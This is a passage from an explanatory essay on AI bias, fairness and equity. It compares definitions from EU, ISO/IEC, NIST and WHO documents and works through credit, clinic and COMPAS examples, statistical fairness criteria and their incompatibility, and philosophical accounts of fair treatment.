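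The lawsuit also shows why accountability and liability need separate names. OpenAI is already accountable to the court, which can question it and impose consequences. Whether it is liable is still in dispute, but it has to answer to the court either way. If it loses, the judgment may still not settle which of its employees, if any, should answer for how the company set up the evaluation.

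## Bias: a deviation from a standard, which may or may not be unfair

The 2019 Guidelines give two accounts of bias in one glossary entry. The Expert Group first calls bias "an inclination of prejudice" towards or against a person, object or position. It then adds that bias "can be good or bad", and reserves "unfair bias" for bias that leads to discriminatory or unfair outcomes.

These accounts are inconsistent. Prejudice is an attitude, and calling someone prejudiced is a criticism, but a set of medical images with too few older women is biased even if nobody involved is prejudiced. The entry is therefore easy to misunderstand. A developer asked about bias in the images may answer that nobody on the team is prejudiced, and the public may take an auditor's report of a harmless bias as an accusation. It would be clearer to treat prejudice as one possible cause of bias and leave it out of the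 definition.

### Definitions with and without a moral judgement

An older definition includes a moral judgement. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum counted a system as biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. By this definition, a credit program that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames is biased, but one that marks down people who repeatedly fail to pay their bills is not, because a lender has good reason to care about that. The phrase "unfair bias" would then be redundant, and a statistical test could not establish bias without a moral argument as well.

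ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines bias without moral judgement, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Treatment can be any action, including a prediction. By this definition, a spam filter is biased against spam, which is what its users want. ISO/IEC distinguish desired from unwanted bias and use "fair" and "unfair" only for a system's results and their effect on society.

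This general definition does not cover every case of statistical bias, which ISO/IEC separately define as a consistent numerical offset from the true value. A credit program that overstates everyone's risk by three percentage points has statistical bias, but it has no bias under the general definition because it treats everyone the same.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council defines bias as differential treatment of groups, and discrimination as differential treatment of individuals based on factors such as ethnicity, culture or religion. Neither definition mentions unfairness, so under a literal reading of the second, a hospital's meal-planning program discriminates if it offers kosher food to Jewish patients. The Council's term "harmful bias", which covers unfair and discriminatory outcomes, is closest to the Expert Group's "unfair bias".

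Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In their example, 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists were women, so both professions deviate from the general population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on what the right standard is and how the imbalance came about. They consider it uninformative to call an algorithm biased without naming the standard.

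Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that Danks and London's definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from a performance standard, but nobody would call either a bias. They adopt the philosopher Thomas Kelly's idea that bias breaks a symmetry that matters in the context, as when a coin lands on heads more often than tails. This fits unequal treatment of groups very well, but it fits plain error less well. They have to describe an inaccurate model as breaking a symmetry between the model and the world, and by that reasoning a crime breaks a symmetry between conduct and the law, so it would count as a bias too. Danks and London's definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of "bias", but that matters little in an audit, where the people involved have to name a standard anyway.

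### An accurate credit model

Suppose a bank lends €10,000 for a year to each of 10,000 people in group A and 10,000 people in group B. Its model predicts default rates of 8% and 12%, and exactly 800 and 1,200 people default. The statistical bias for a group is

average predicted risk − actual default rate,

which is zero for both groups. But the gap between the groups has a history. Employers and lenders shut out the parents of the people in group B, who now have less to fall back on when they lose a job.

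If the bank loses the whole loan when someone defaults, and wants only to break even, it must charge interest of p / (1 − p), where p is the risk of default. Borrowers in group A pay 8.7%, or €870, and those in group B pay 13.6%, or €1,364. Although the model has made no statistical error, the people in group B, whose parents were shut out, pay €494 more for the same loan.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a bioethics paper, discusses a similar bank. It is natural to see no bias there because the model assesses risk accurately, and also natural to see bias because the risk itself results from injustice. According to the paper, someone who calls an algorithm biased in a policy debate is usually demanding that somebody change it, and it is authoritarian to press a moral demand that others can reasonably reject. The paper would therefore allow the charge of bias only where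 it is publicly justifiable that using the algorithm would wrongfully cause or worsen unjust inequalities.

The paper is right that people move from a description to a demand without noticing. But its remedy goes too far, because it defaults to the least demanding view wherever reasonable people disagree. In this example, the bank could probably carry on as before just because the dispute is hard. A critic of the bank can avoid mixing description with demand by stating the facts separately: the predictions are accurate, group B pays €494 more, and past exclusion explains the gap. Both sides can then argue about whether that is unfair.

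Even if charging group B more is unfair, changing the predictions would be a poor remedy. If the bank pretended that group B's risk was 8% and charged accordingly, it would lose about €4.3 million on those loans. It could instead keep the accurate predictions and change its prices. Charging everyone 11.1%, or €1,111, would cover all the losses, but group A would pay €241 more than before. Someone would still have to decide whether group A should bear that cost, and that decision doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

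A model with zero bias for a group can also give inaccurate risks for the people in it. Half of group B might have a default risk of 4% and the other half 20%. A model that gave everyone in the group a risk of 12% would match the group's default rate, but the safer half would pay €1,364 when their risk would justify about €417.

### A clinic that corrects its own records

Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 patients from one group, 120 of whom have been diagnosed with a disease, so the recorded rate is 12%. The clinic suspects that its doctors miss cases in this group, so it tests a random 440 of the 880 undiagnosed patients and finds 10 more cases. That suggests about 20 missed cases among the 880, or 140 cases in all. The clinic then deliberately adjusts its model to predict an average risk of 14%.

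Compared with the records, the model's predictions look two percentage points too high. But ISO/IEC's definition of statistical bias uses the true rate as the standard, and by that standard the model is about right and the records are wrong. The adjustment may also be fair. If the clinic offers a specialist appointment to anyone with a predicted risk of 13% or more, a typical patient in this group will get one only because of the adjustment.

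The clinic's justification depends on the extra tests. Ten cases is a small number, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 16%. Without any tests, the clinic could not tell a correction from a prejudice about the group, and might send healthy people for examinations they don't need.

In a bolder version that Danks and London describe, developers of a model that allocates health care might train it on data that reflects the population as it ought to be, so that the model doesn't help preserve an injustice. Such a model departs from the actual population as well as from the records. That could be defensible for dividing up a budget, but it would be dangerous for diagnosis, where a doctor needs to know how ill the patient actually is.

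The table shows how the verdict on each model changes with the standard.

| Standard | Credit model | Clinic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | Unbiased | Biased by two points |
| True rates | Unbiased, if the bank recorded every default | Unbiased, if the estimate of missed cases is right |
| Same treatment for every group | Biased, since group B pays more | Biased, if only this group gets an adjustment |
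| No unreasonable grounds for a disadvantage | Disputed, because past exclusion raised the risk | Unbiased, since missed cases are a good reason |

### Where bias enters

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for NIST, sorts biases into three classes. Systemic bias comes from institutional rules and habits that favour some social groups, with or without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias comes from systematic errors in data and algorithms, such as an unrepresentative sample. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts, which people often take without noticing.

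A single clinic can have all three kinds of bias. If it opens only during office hours, few shift workers appear in its records, which is a systemic bias. A model trained on those records may misjudge shift workers, which is a statistical bias. A doctor may then trust the model's low score over the patient's account, which is a human bias. Schwartz and colleagues argue that efforts to reduce bias focus too much on data and algorithms. In this example, a developer could spend months reweighting the records, even though longer opening hours would do more good.

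Bias can enter a system at several points, including sampling. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) uses the term coverage bias for a mismatch between the people in a dataset and the people the model makes predictions about. In an example from Danks and London, a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh would learn that city's driving customs, so it might be biased for the United States even if it is unbiased for Pittsburgh.

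A better sample does not always solve the problem. Programs that guess a person's gender from their face often mistake young boys for girls, and mistake women for men more often as the women get older. Schwartz and colleagues explain that accuracy depends partly on how much male and female faces differ within an age or ethnic group, so some of the errors would probably remain even with a perfectly representative dataset.

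Labels, the answers from which a model learns, are a less visible source of bias. The clinic's labels were diagnoses, which are not the same as illnesses. Similarly, a program that predicts reoffending may learn from arrests, although police do not catch every offender and may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Faulty labels are hard to detect because developers usually test a model on the same kind of records they trained it on, so the test labels contain the same fault.

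A proxy is a measurable fact that stands in for something else. An address can be a proxy for ethnicity, and an American program used health-care costs as a proxy for health needs. Danks and London also raise the reverse case, in which gender is the proxy because it correlates with a job-relevant trait that is unobjectionable to use but hard to measure. They leave open whether an employer's program may then use gender. The answer should generally be no, since a woman who has the trait would be denied the job because other women lack it.

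Developers also introduce bias on purpose, because it can make a model more accurate. The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts (leaving aside noise in the outcomes themselves):

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a bank has made only 20 loans in a small town where the true default rate is 12%. The default rate among those loans is an unbiased estimate of the true rate, but with so few loans it will typically be off by about 7.3 percentage points. If the bank instead averages it with a national rate of 10%, the estimate will be one point too low on average, but the typical error falls to about 3.8 points. The bank benefits from the smaller error, but the same method can disadvantage a small minority whose borrowers are safer than average, because it raises their estimated risk towards everyone else's.

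Finally, bias can enter when an organisation deploys a system. A model built at a research hospital may recommend treatments that a rural clinic has no staff to provide. Users can also misread an output. Danks and London imagine a surveillance system that gives each person a "surveillance value", which could mean the probability that they are doing something suspicious or uncertainty about who they are. An officer who mistakes uncertainty for suspicion will follow people only because a blurry photograph made them hard to identify.

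### Measuring bias

Every measurement of bias compares two things, and the choice of what to compare sets the standard. Comparing predictions with outcomes, as in the credit example, tests for statistical bias. Comparing selection rates across groups tests for one kind of equal treatment, and comparing error rates across groups tests for another. These comparisons can conflict, which is a problem for any definition of fairness.

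American employment law has a rough test for selection rates, called the four-fifths rule. As Schwartz and colleagues described it in 2022, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Courts have also looked at statistical significance, meaning whether chance could easily explain the gap. The two tests can give different results, as these made-up employers show.

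| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Medium | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | No |
| Very large | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | No |

The small employer's ratio falls below four-fifths, but this may be due to chance. The very large employer's gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but it may be too small to matter much to any one applicant. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show both that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance and that it is large enough to matter in practice.

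Group comparisons can also miss harm to individuals. A program that scores recorded interviews might give disabled and non-disabled applicants the same average score and still reject a capable applicant because of a stammer. US disability law treats this as "screening out" an individual, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that closing the gap between groups will not necessarily prevent it.

### Language models and job applications

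Researchers often test language models for bias by changing only one detail. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned a gender and race to about 361,000 CVs and asked models to score them. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, and black men scored lower than comparable applicants. At a given cut-off, the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

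Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet on deciding whom to interview. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in earlier, simpler tests, but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring women over men and black candidates over white ones. When the researchers found and neutralised the models' internal representations of race and gender, the gap fell below 2.5% in every test.

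The studies' results match for women but are opposite for black men. Both could be right, because they used different models, CVs and tasks. But an employer can't infer the direction of a model's bias from a study of another model, or even of the same model with different instructions. The models in both studies are also several generations old, which is another reason for employers to run such tests on the system they use.

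Both studies assume that two people with the same CV should get the same result whatever their gender or race. By that standard, favouring black candidates is as much a bias as favouring white ones. Someone who believes that employers should make up for past exclusion might object less to favouring black candidates, but would still have reason to object to a preference that no employer had chosen or knew about. The standard also doesn't account for how discrimination may have affected the CVs themselves. If discrimination kept an applicant out of a good university, even a model that ignores race will score that applicant lower for not having attended one.

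The choice of standard matters just as much for models that imitate people. The *Robots, safety, and bias* page of the research group Civic and Responsible AI lists a 2026 benchmark by Yoldas and colleagues, who found that language models driving cars can inherit human drivers' biases about when to yield to pedestrians. If the standard is how people drive, a model that copies those habits perfectly has no bias, but pedestrians would probably choose a different standard.

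## Fairness: just outcomes and just procedures

The Expert Group's 2019 Guidelines acknowledge that people interpret fairness in many ways, and divide their own principle into a substantive side and a procedural side. The substantive side concerns what people end up with. It includes a just distribution, freedom from unfair bias, equal opportunity and proportionality. Equal opportunity means a fair chance of access to education, goods, services and technology. Proportionality means that an organisation uses no more intrusive means than its aim requires and weighs competing interests.

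Proportionality is the least obvious of these. Suppose a landlord's program reads applicants' private messages to predict who will pay the rent late. Even if it predicts well and treats every applicant alike, it is disproportionate because it uses far more of their private information than a landlord needs.

The procedural side of fairness is the ability to contest a decision made by an AI system or its human operators and to obtain redress. This requires an identifiable party who is accountable for the decision and an explicable decision-making process. The Expert Group's definition of fairness therefore includes accountability and explicability.

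A decision can be fair in its outcome but not its procedure, or the reverse. Suppose a city's program gives nursery places to exactly the right children, but parents who suspect a mistake have nobody to contact. The outcome is just, but the procedure is not. A second city has a prompt, well-staffed appeals panel, but its rules give priority to homeowners' children. When parents who rent appeal, the panel will correctly find that the program followed its rules, and the outcome will remain unjust.

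Other authors use "procedural" for something weaker. Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, start from the idea that fair decisions are not arbitrary, and treat procedural fairness as a set of constraints, such as applying a rule consistently and impartially. They observe that such constraints seem "normatively empty" because they do not settle which rule to apply, and the second city's rule would meet them. They also argue that supposedly neutral procedures tend to reflect a particular moral view. For example, drawing lots for nursery places treats every child alike, but it assumes that no child needs a place more than another. A medical review, *Ethical challenges and evolving strategies in the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), defines procedural justice simply as fair decision-making. The Expert Group's version is more useful to someone who has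 lost out, because a parent with a single rejection letter cannot check whether the city was consistent but can appeal.

### Non-discrimination law covers less than fairness

EU law defines non-discrimination, one part of substantive fairness, much more exactly than the other parts. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) prohibits discrimination in employment because of religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. Directive 2000/43/EC, from the same year, prohibits discrimination because of racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, healthcare, social security, and goods and services, including housing. Separate directives cover sex discrimination.

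Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. For example, a recruitment program might subtract points from every applicant over 55. ERA, the Academy of European Law, explains in its training material that the law also protects people whom others mistake for members of a protected group, or who are associated with one. In the case it cites, a shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. A program that infers ethnicity from surnames may therefore discriminate even against people whose ethnicity it gets wrong.

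Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A hiring program that accepts only people who graduated in the past five years excludes mostly older applicants without using anyone's age, so the employer has to justify the rule. Wanting up-to-date technical knowledge may be a legitimate aim, but a short test would measure that knowledge better than a graduation date, so the rule is probably not necessary.

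Direct discrimination generally has no such defence, although the directives contain exceptions, including some for age. Accurate statistics are not a defence either. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down a provision that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums.

Fairness covers more than these laws, which apply only to listed characteristics and areas of life. A bank that refuses loans to older people breaks neither of the 2000 directives, though national law may forbid it. A program that rejects job applicants for their choice of typeface is unfair to them, but typeface is not a protected characteristic.

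Discrimination also requires a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, in which someone objects to doing worse than another person, from non-comparative ones, in which they object to doing worse than they should have. If a marking program ignores the last page of every exam script, every candidate has a non-comparative complaint, but none can claim direct discrimination. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this a complaint about fairness or about justice. Under the 2019 Guidelines, it counts as a complaint about fairness, at least procedural fairness, because the candidates should be able to contest their marks.

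### Three statistical tests of fairness

The four-fifths rule in American employment law compares only selection rates. Computer scientists have developed many other comparisons between groups. Suppose a program labels defendants as high-risk or low-risk, and researchers later find out who reoffended. Each defendant then falls into one of four categories, depending on the label and whether the defendant reoffended.

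| | Labelled low-risk | Labelled high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |
| Reoffended | False negative (FN) | True positive (TP) |

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven criteria that researchers have proposed for such programs. Most of the debate concerns three kinds:

- Equal selection rates, or statistical parity: the program labels the same share of each group high-risk.
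- Equal error rates: the groups have the same false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), and the same false negative rate, FNR = FN / (FN + TP). The FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk, and the FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low-risk.
- Equal predictive value: the groups have the same positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), which is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend. Calibration is the matching test for numerical scores. It requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.

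Different people care about different criteria. A judge who sees a high-risk label wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is the PPV. A defendant who was never going to reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled high-risk, which is the FPR. Someone asking why a jail holds mostly one group cares about selection rates.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers equal selection rates suitable for jobs and university places but hard to justify for predicting crime. Hedden points out that even a program that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would select groups at different rates if one group reoffended more often. Chouldechova also warns that calibration does not guarantee equal positive predictive value (PPV) at a given cut-off. Suppose the program labels anyone with a risk above 50% as high-risk. If everyone given that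 label has a 90% risk in one group and a 60% risk in the other, the PPVs will be 90% and 60%, even though every score is accurate.

### Why a program usually cannot pass every test

The PPV and the two error rates are tied together by a third quantity, the base rate p, which is the share of a group that reoffends. For a group of N people, the link takes three steps to derive:

1. The number of people who reoffend is pN, and the program catches all of them except the share FNR. So TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
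2. Rearranging PPV = TP / (TP + FP) gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The number of people who do not reoffend is (1 − p)N, so FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

Putting the first two results into the third, and cancelling N, gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must also differ. The table shows this for two groups that each have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

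| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffend and labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| All labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

In both groups, one in five high-risk labels is wrong. But the program labels more people high-risk in group A, which also has fewer people who will not reoffend. A person in group A who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as a similar person in the other group.

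Equalising the FPRs creates a gap in another measure. Lowering group A's FPR to 5% at the same PPV would mean missing 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 100. Raising group B's FPR to 20% at the same FNR would mean 160 wrong labels, half of all the labels in that group. A better program might cut group A's wrong labels from 100 to 25 without missing any more reoffenders. The error rates would then be equal, but the PPV would be 94% in group A and still 80% in group B.

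The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the program predicts perfectly. It also disappears if the program never flags anyone who would not reoffend, which gives a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, and misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Real programs for predicting crime are far less accurate than that.

The identity is arithmetic, so it applies to a judge's hunches as much as to software. Which test a court should give up depends partly on what happens to people labeled high-risk. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. If those penalties are twelve months and two months, non-reoffenders serve an average of four months in group A and two and a half in group B. If the label instead brings help, such as a place in a training scheme, a false positive does the person little harm,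 and the concern is for people who are wrongly passed over.

### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova's result came out of an argument about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about topics such as past arrests, offending among friends and family, work, housing and drug use, but not race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw its scores when deciding whom to detain before trial. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) recounts that black defendants whom police did not arrest again within two years were 1.9 times as likely as comparable white defendants to be labelled high-risk.

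Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers concluded much the same about the individual scores. ProPublica had tested error rates, while its critics tested predictive value and calibration.

Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants and found that both sides were factually correct. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its positive predictive value was about equal for the two groups at cut-offs of 4 and above. Its error rates were unequal at every cut-off, including ProPublica's 4 and the 7 that some critics preferred. Because the recorded base rates differed (51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants), COMPAS could not have had both equal predictive value and equal error rates.

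However, the identity does not explain the whole gap. With base rates of 51% and 39%, and equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, not 1.9. Most of the rest came from unequal FNRs. COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which further raised the false positive rate for black defendants. Northpointe's choice of equal predictive value made some gap unavoidable but did not determine its size.

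The error rates alone were therefore too little evidence for ProPublica to conclude that the program was biased. Northpointe called the gap "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules", but even an unavoidable gap can be unfair if a court locks people up because of the label. The base rates are also open to question, since the data recorded new arrests rather than new crimes.

### Coins, rooms and people

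Many scholars concluded from results like Chouldechova's that every predictive program must be unfair in some way. Hedden argues that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness, so a program can fail them without being unfair. Hedden supports this with an imaginary case in which nothing unfair happens.

Each person receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. A program reports each coin's label as that person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly their labeled rates, the results are as follows.

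| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The program ignores which room a person is in, uses the only relevant fact, and predicts as well as anyone could. Yet it fails ten of Hedden's eleven criteria, even though the base rates are equal. It fails them because room A has more clear cases, while the coins in room B are all close to even. It meets only the calibration criterion, since a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance in either room.

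This is a convincing argument that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. But Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and therefore the facts a program uses. Failing one of the other criteria may still be evidence that something is wrong.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a direct reply, that predictions about people are morally different from predictions about coins. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas COMPAS predicts what a defendant will do from what similar people did. This difference raises the question of why one group has more clear cases than another. Suppose the people in room A are loan applicants with long credit histories, the people in room B are recent immigrants about whom the bank knows little, and "heads" means failing to repay. The bank refuses anyone with a risk above 50%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but among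 people who would have repaid, it refuses three in ten of the first group and four in ten of the immigrants. If the immigrants are hard to assess only because the bank never asked for their rent records, they have good reason to complain. An auditor who finds unequal error rates should therefore investigate their cause before deciding whether the system is unfair.

Calibration has the opposite weakness, since an unfair program can pass that test. The earlier model that gave everyone in one group a 12% risk was calibrated, although half of them had a risk of only 4%. In the abstract of the talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel likewise writes that calibration is generally desirable but does little to guarantee equitable decisions. He argues that it is often better to treat people with similar risks similarly.

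Calibration can also conflict with the law. Hedden imagines unlabelled coins about which we know only that they land heads 10% of the time in room A and 30% in room B. A program can be calibrated only if it takes the room into account. Hedden would be inclined to allow this, and to give up the rule that a program should ignore group membership. If the rooms were ethnic groups and the coins were loans, a bank in the EU that followed this advice would probably be committing direct discrimination.

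Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle for choosing between fairness criteria. People who are equal in the feature that justifies different outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of traits such as race. If only actual future reoffending could justify detention, then non-reoffenders of every race should face the same chance of being detained, which supports equal false positive rates. Someone who thinks a high risk of reoffending is enough to justify detention will instead compare people with equal risks, and will probably favour calibration. The principle helpfully turns the disagreement into one about what justifies detention, which people can debate without knowing any statistics.

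Hedden also separates predictions from decisions. A fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, and the reverse is also possible. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) defends medical programs that work better for disadvantaged patients than for others, even though such programs fail the usual fairness tests. For example, if doctors miss more skin cancers on dark skin, a program that is especially good at detecting them there may make the final diagnoses more equal. Testing the program without the doctors would count its uneven performance as a fault.

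### Accurate predictions in an unequal society

Green thinks all of these tests examine too little. In the worked example, a perfect program would label 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Its error rates would be zero in both groups and every label would be correct, so it would be judged fair on both measures. But if group A's base rate is higher because of past and present discrimination, detaining everyone with a label would punish that group for conditions it did not choose.

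Green calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness, because it covers only whether a decision treated like cases alike when it was made. Drawing on theories of substantive equality, which aim to end the domination of some social groups by others, Green proposes two kinds of reform. A relational response reduces the disparities that exist before the decision, and a structural response reduces the harm that follows from it. In American university admissions, a relational response would be better schools for black children, and a structural response would be more ways to live comfortably without a degree. Each would make it matter less whether a university judges everyone by a single standard or gives disadvantaged applicants extra credit.

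The relational response does provide the escape from the mathematics that the paper's title refers to. If group A's base rate fell from 50% to 20%, the same PPV and FNR would give it a false positive rate of 5%, the same as group B's. The structural response leaves the error rates unchanged but reduces the harm that errors cause. If people labelled high-risk were given a lift to the courthouse instead of being jailed, 100 people in group A would still be labelled by mistake, but they would lose very little.

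Neither reform helps a judge who has to decide about a defendant now. As long as courts detain people on the basis of risk scores, someone has to choose the cut-off, and statistical tests show who will be affected by the errors. Green's objection that these tests make detention look like the only possible response to risk is still a fair warning to legislators.

Green and Hedden give overlapping practical advice, though they seem to be on opposite sides. Like Green, Hedden recommends looking beyond the program, for instance to criminal justice reform, reparations or different risk thresholds for different groups. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poorer drivers, where a city could keep the charge and cut poorer people's taxes. Hedden would call the charge fair in itself, whereas Green would judge it together with its context. Green's approach is safer when nobody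 has promised the tax cut. The 2019 Guidelines are closer to Green, since a just distribution of benefits and costs depends on what happens to people and not only on how well a program predicts.

### More than the absence of bias

Researchers in medical AI often equate fairness with a lack of bias. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025) defines AI fairness as "absence of AI bias" and gives the example of an algorithm for measuring blood oxygen that is less accurate on darker skin.

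Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) reject this equation in *Beyond bias and discrimination*. They describe a health insurer whose program uses smoking status but not race or income. The program treats smokers as having chosen to incur medical costs, so it raises their premiums or ranks them last for subsidised care. In the United States, smoking is especially common among people who live in harsh conditions and already struggle to get treatment. The program can therefore make the worst-off people worse off even if it estimates smokers' costs correctly.

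Giovanola and Tiribelli divide fairness into three components. The first two come from the philosopher John Rawls. Fair equality of opportunity means that arbitrary facts, such as the family someone was born into, should not determine their chances in life. The difference principle permits inequalities only if the overall arrangement also works for the worst-off. The third component, taken from Rainer Forst, is an equal right to justification, which means that nobody should have to live under relations that others cannot adequately justify to them. They base all three on respect for people, both as equals and as individuals with their own commitments and ways of life.

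The smoker example shows why Giovanola and Tiribelli add the third component. Even if the insurer set the premiums justly, a customer who could not find out how the program had classified her, or object to it, would have no say in a matter that affects her health. In a later summary, Tiribelli (2023) concludes that designers and decision-makers should ensure that people can learn how a program profiles them and on what information, and that they get support if they contest the result or nobody answers their request for reasons. These duties resemble the procedural side of the 2019 Guidelines, but the reason for them differs. The Expert Group values explanations because they help people obtain redress, while Giovanola and Tiribelli hold that refusing to give reasons is itself a failure to treat people as equals.

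Their argument that unbiased programs can be unfair is sound, and the second city's nursery rules are another example. Their positive account of fairness is harder to apply. Rawls wrote the difference principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it is unclear how a hospital would check whether a single program satisfies it. The list of principles is also unsettled. *Weapons of moral construction?* (2022), by the same two authors, keeps equality of opportunity and the right to justification but replaces the difference principle with "fair equality of relationship". The right to justification is the easiest of these to test. An auditor can pose as a customer, ask the insurer why the premium went up, and see whether anyone replies with a reason the customer could dispute.

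## Equity: treating people differently because their needs differ

A hospital that gives every patient a ten-minute appointment treats them equally. A deaf patient who needs a sign-language interpreter will get less out of those ten minutes than other patients. If the hospital books twenty minutes for that patient, it gives up equal treatment for the sake of equity.

"Equality" can refer to treatment or to results. Giving a longer appointment to a patient who needs more time makes treatment less equal in order to make results more equal. Health economists divide equity into horizontal equity, which means the same care for people with the same need, and vertical equity, which means more care for people with greater need.

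Public health researchers usually reserve the word "inequity" for differences in health that are both avoidable and unfair. Old people die at higher rates than young people, which is an inequality but not an inequity. If people in a poor district die earlier because their only clinic closed, the difference is an inequity. Applying this definition requires first deciding what is unfair, so the meaning of equity depends on fairness.

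Fairness is broader than equity, and it sometimes requires ignoring need. An examiner should give the same mark for the same answer, even if one candidate needs the qualification more. Extra time for a candidate with dyslexia is different because it removes an obstacle to showing what the candidate knows without changing the marking standard.

### How guidance uses the word

The World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health makes "inclusiveness and equity" one of its six principles. Part of this principle is that developers should make systems accessible, by considering different languages and abilities and by building tools that can run on the devices and networks of poorer countries. The guidance also appeared as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022) from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

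The guidance calls bias a threat to equity because bias is "a departure, often arbitrary, from equal treatment". But it also recommends treating some people differently. If a dataset contains too few people from a minority, developers may need to make that minority's share of the data larger than its share of the population. The guidance also asks for special protection for vulnerable people. These recommendations are consistent with its objection to bias only if "equal treatment" means equally good results. For example, a program for diagnosing skin cancer may need thousands of extra images of dark skin before it works as well on dark skin as on light skin.

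UNESCO's Recommendation places equity under fairness and non-discrimination. Its guidance for developers and users of AI is to consider the specific needs of groups such as disabled people and speakers of different languages, but it assigns member states the duty to promote "equity" between town and country and among all persons.

The 2019 Guidelines call for an "equal and just distribution" of benefits and costs, and for "equitable access" through universal design, but do not define equity. The NIST framework says fairness includes concerns for equality and equity. Neither text would help a hospital decide whether to give every patient ten minutes or to give a deaf patient twenty.

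### A program that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals offer some patients with complex illnesses care-management schemes, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used programs. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million Americans a year.

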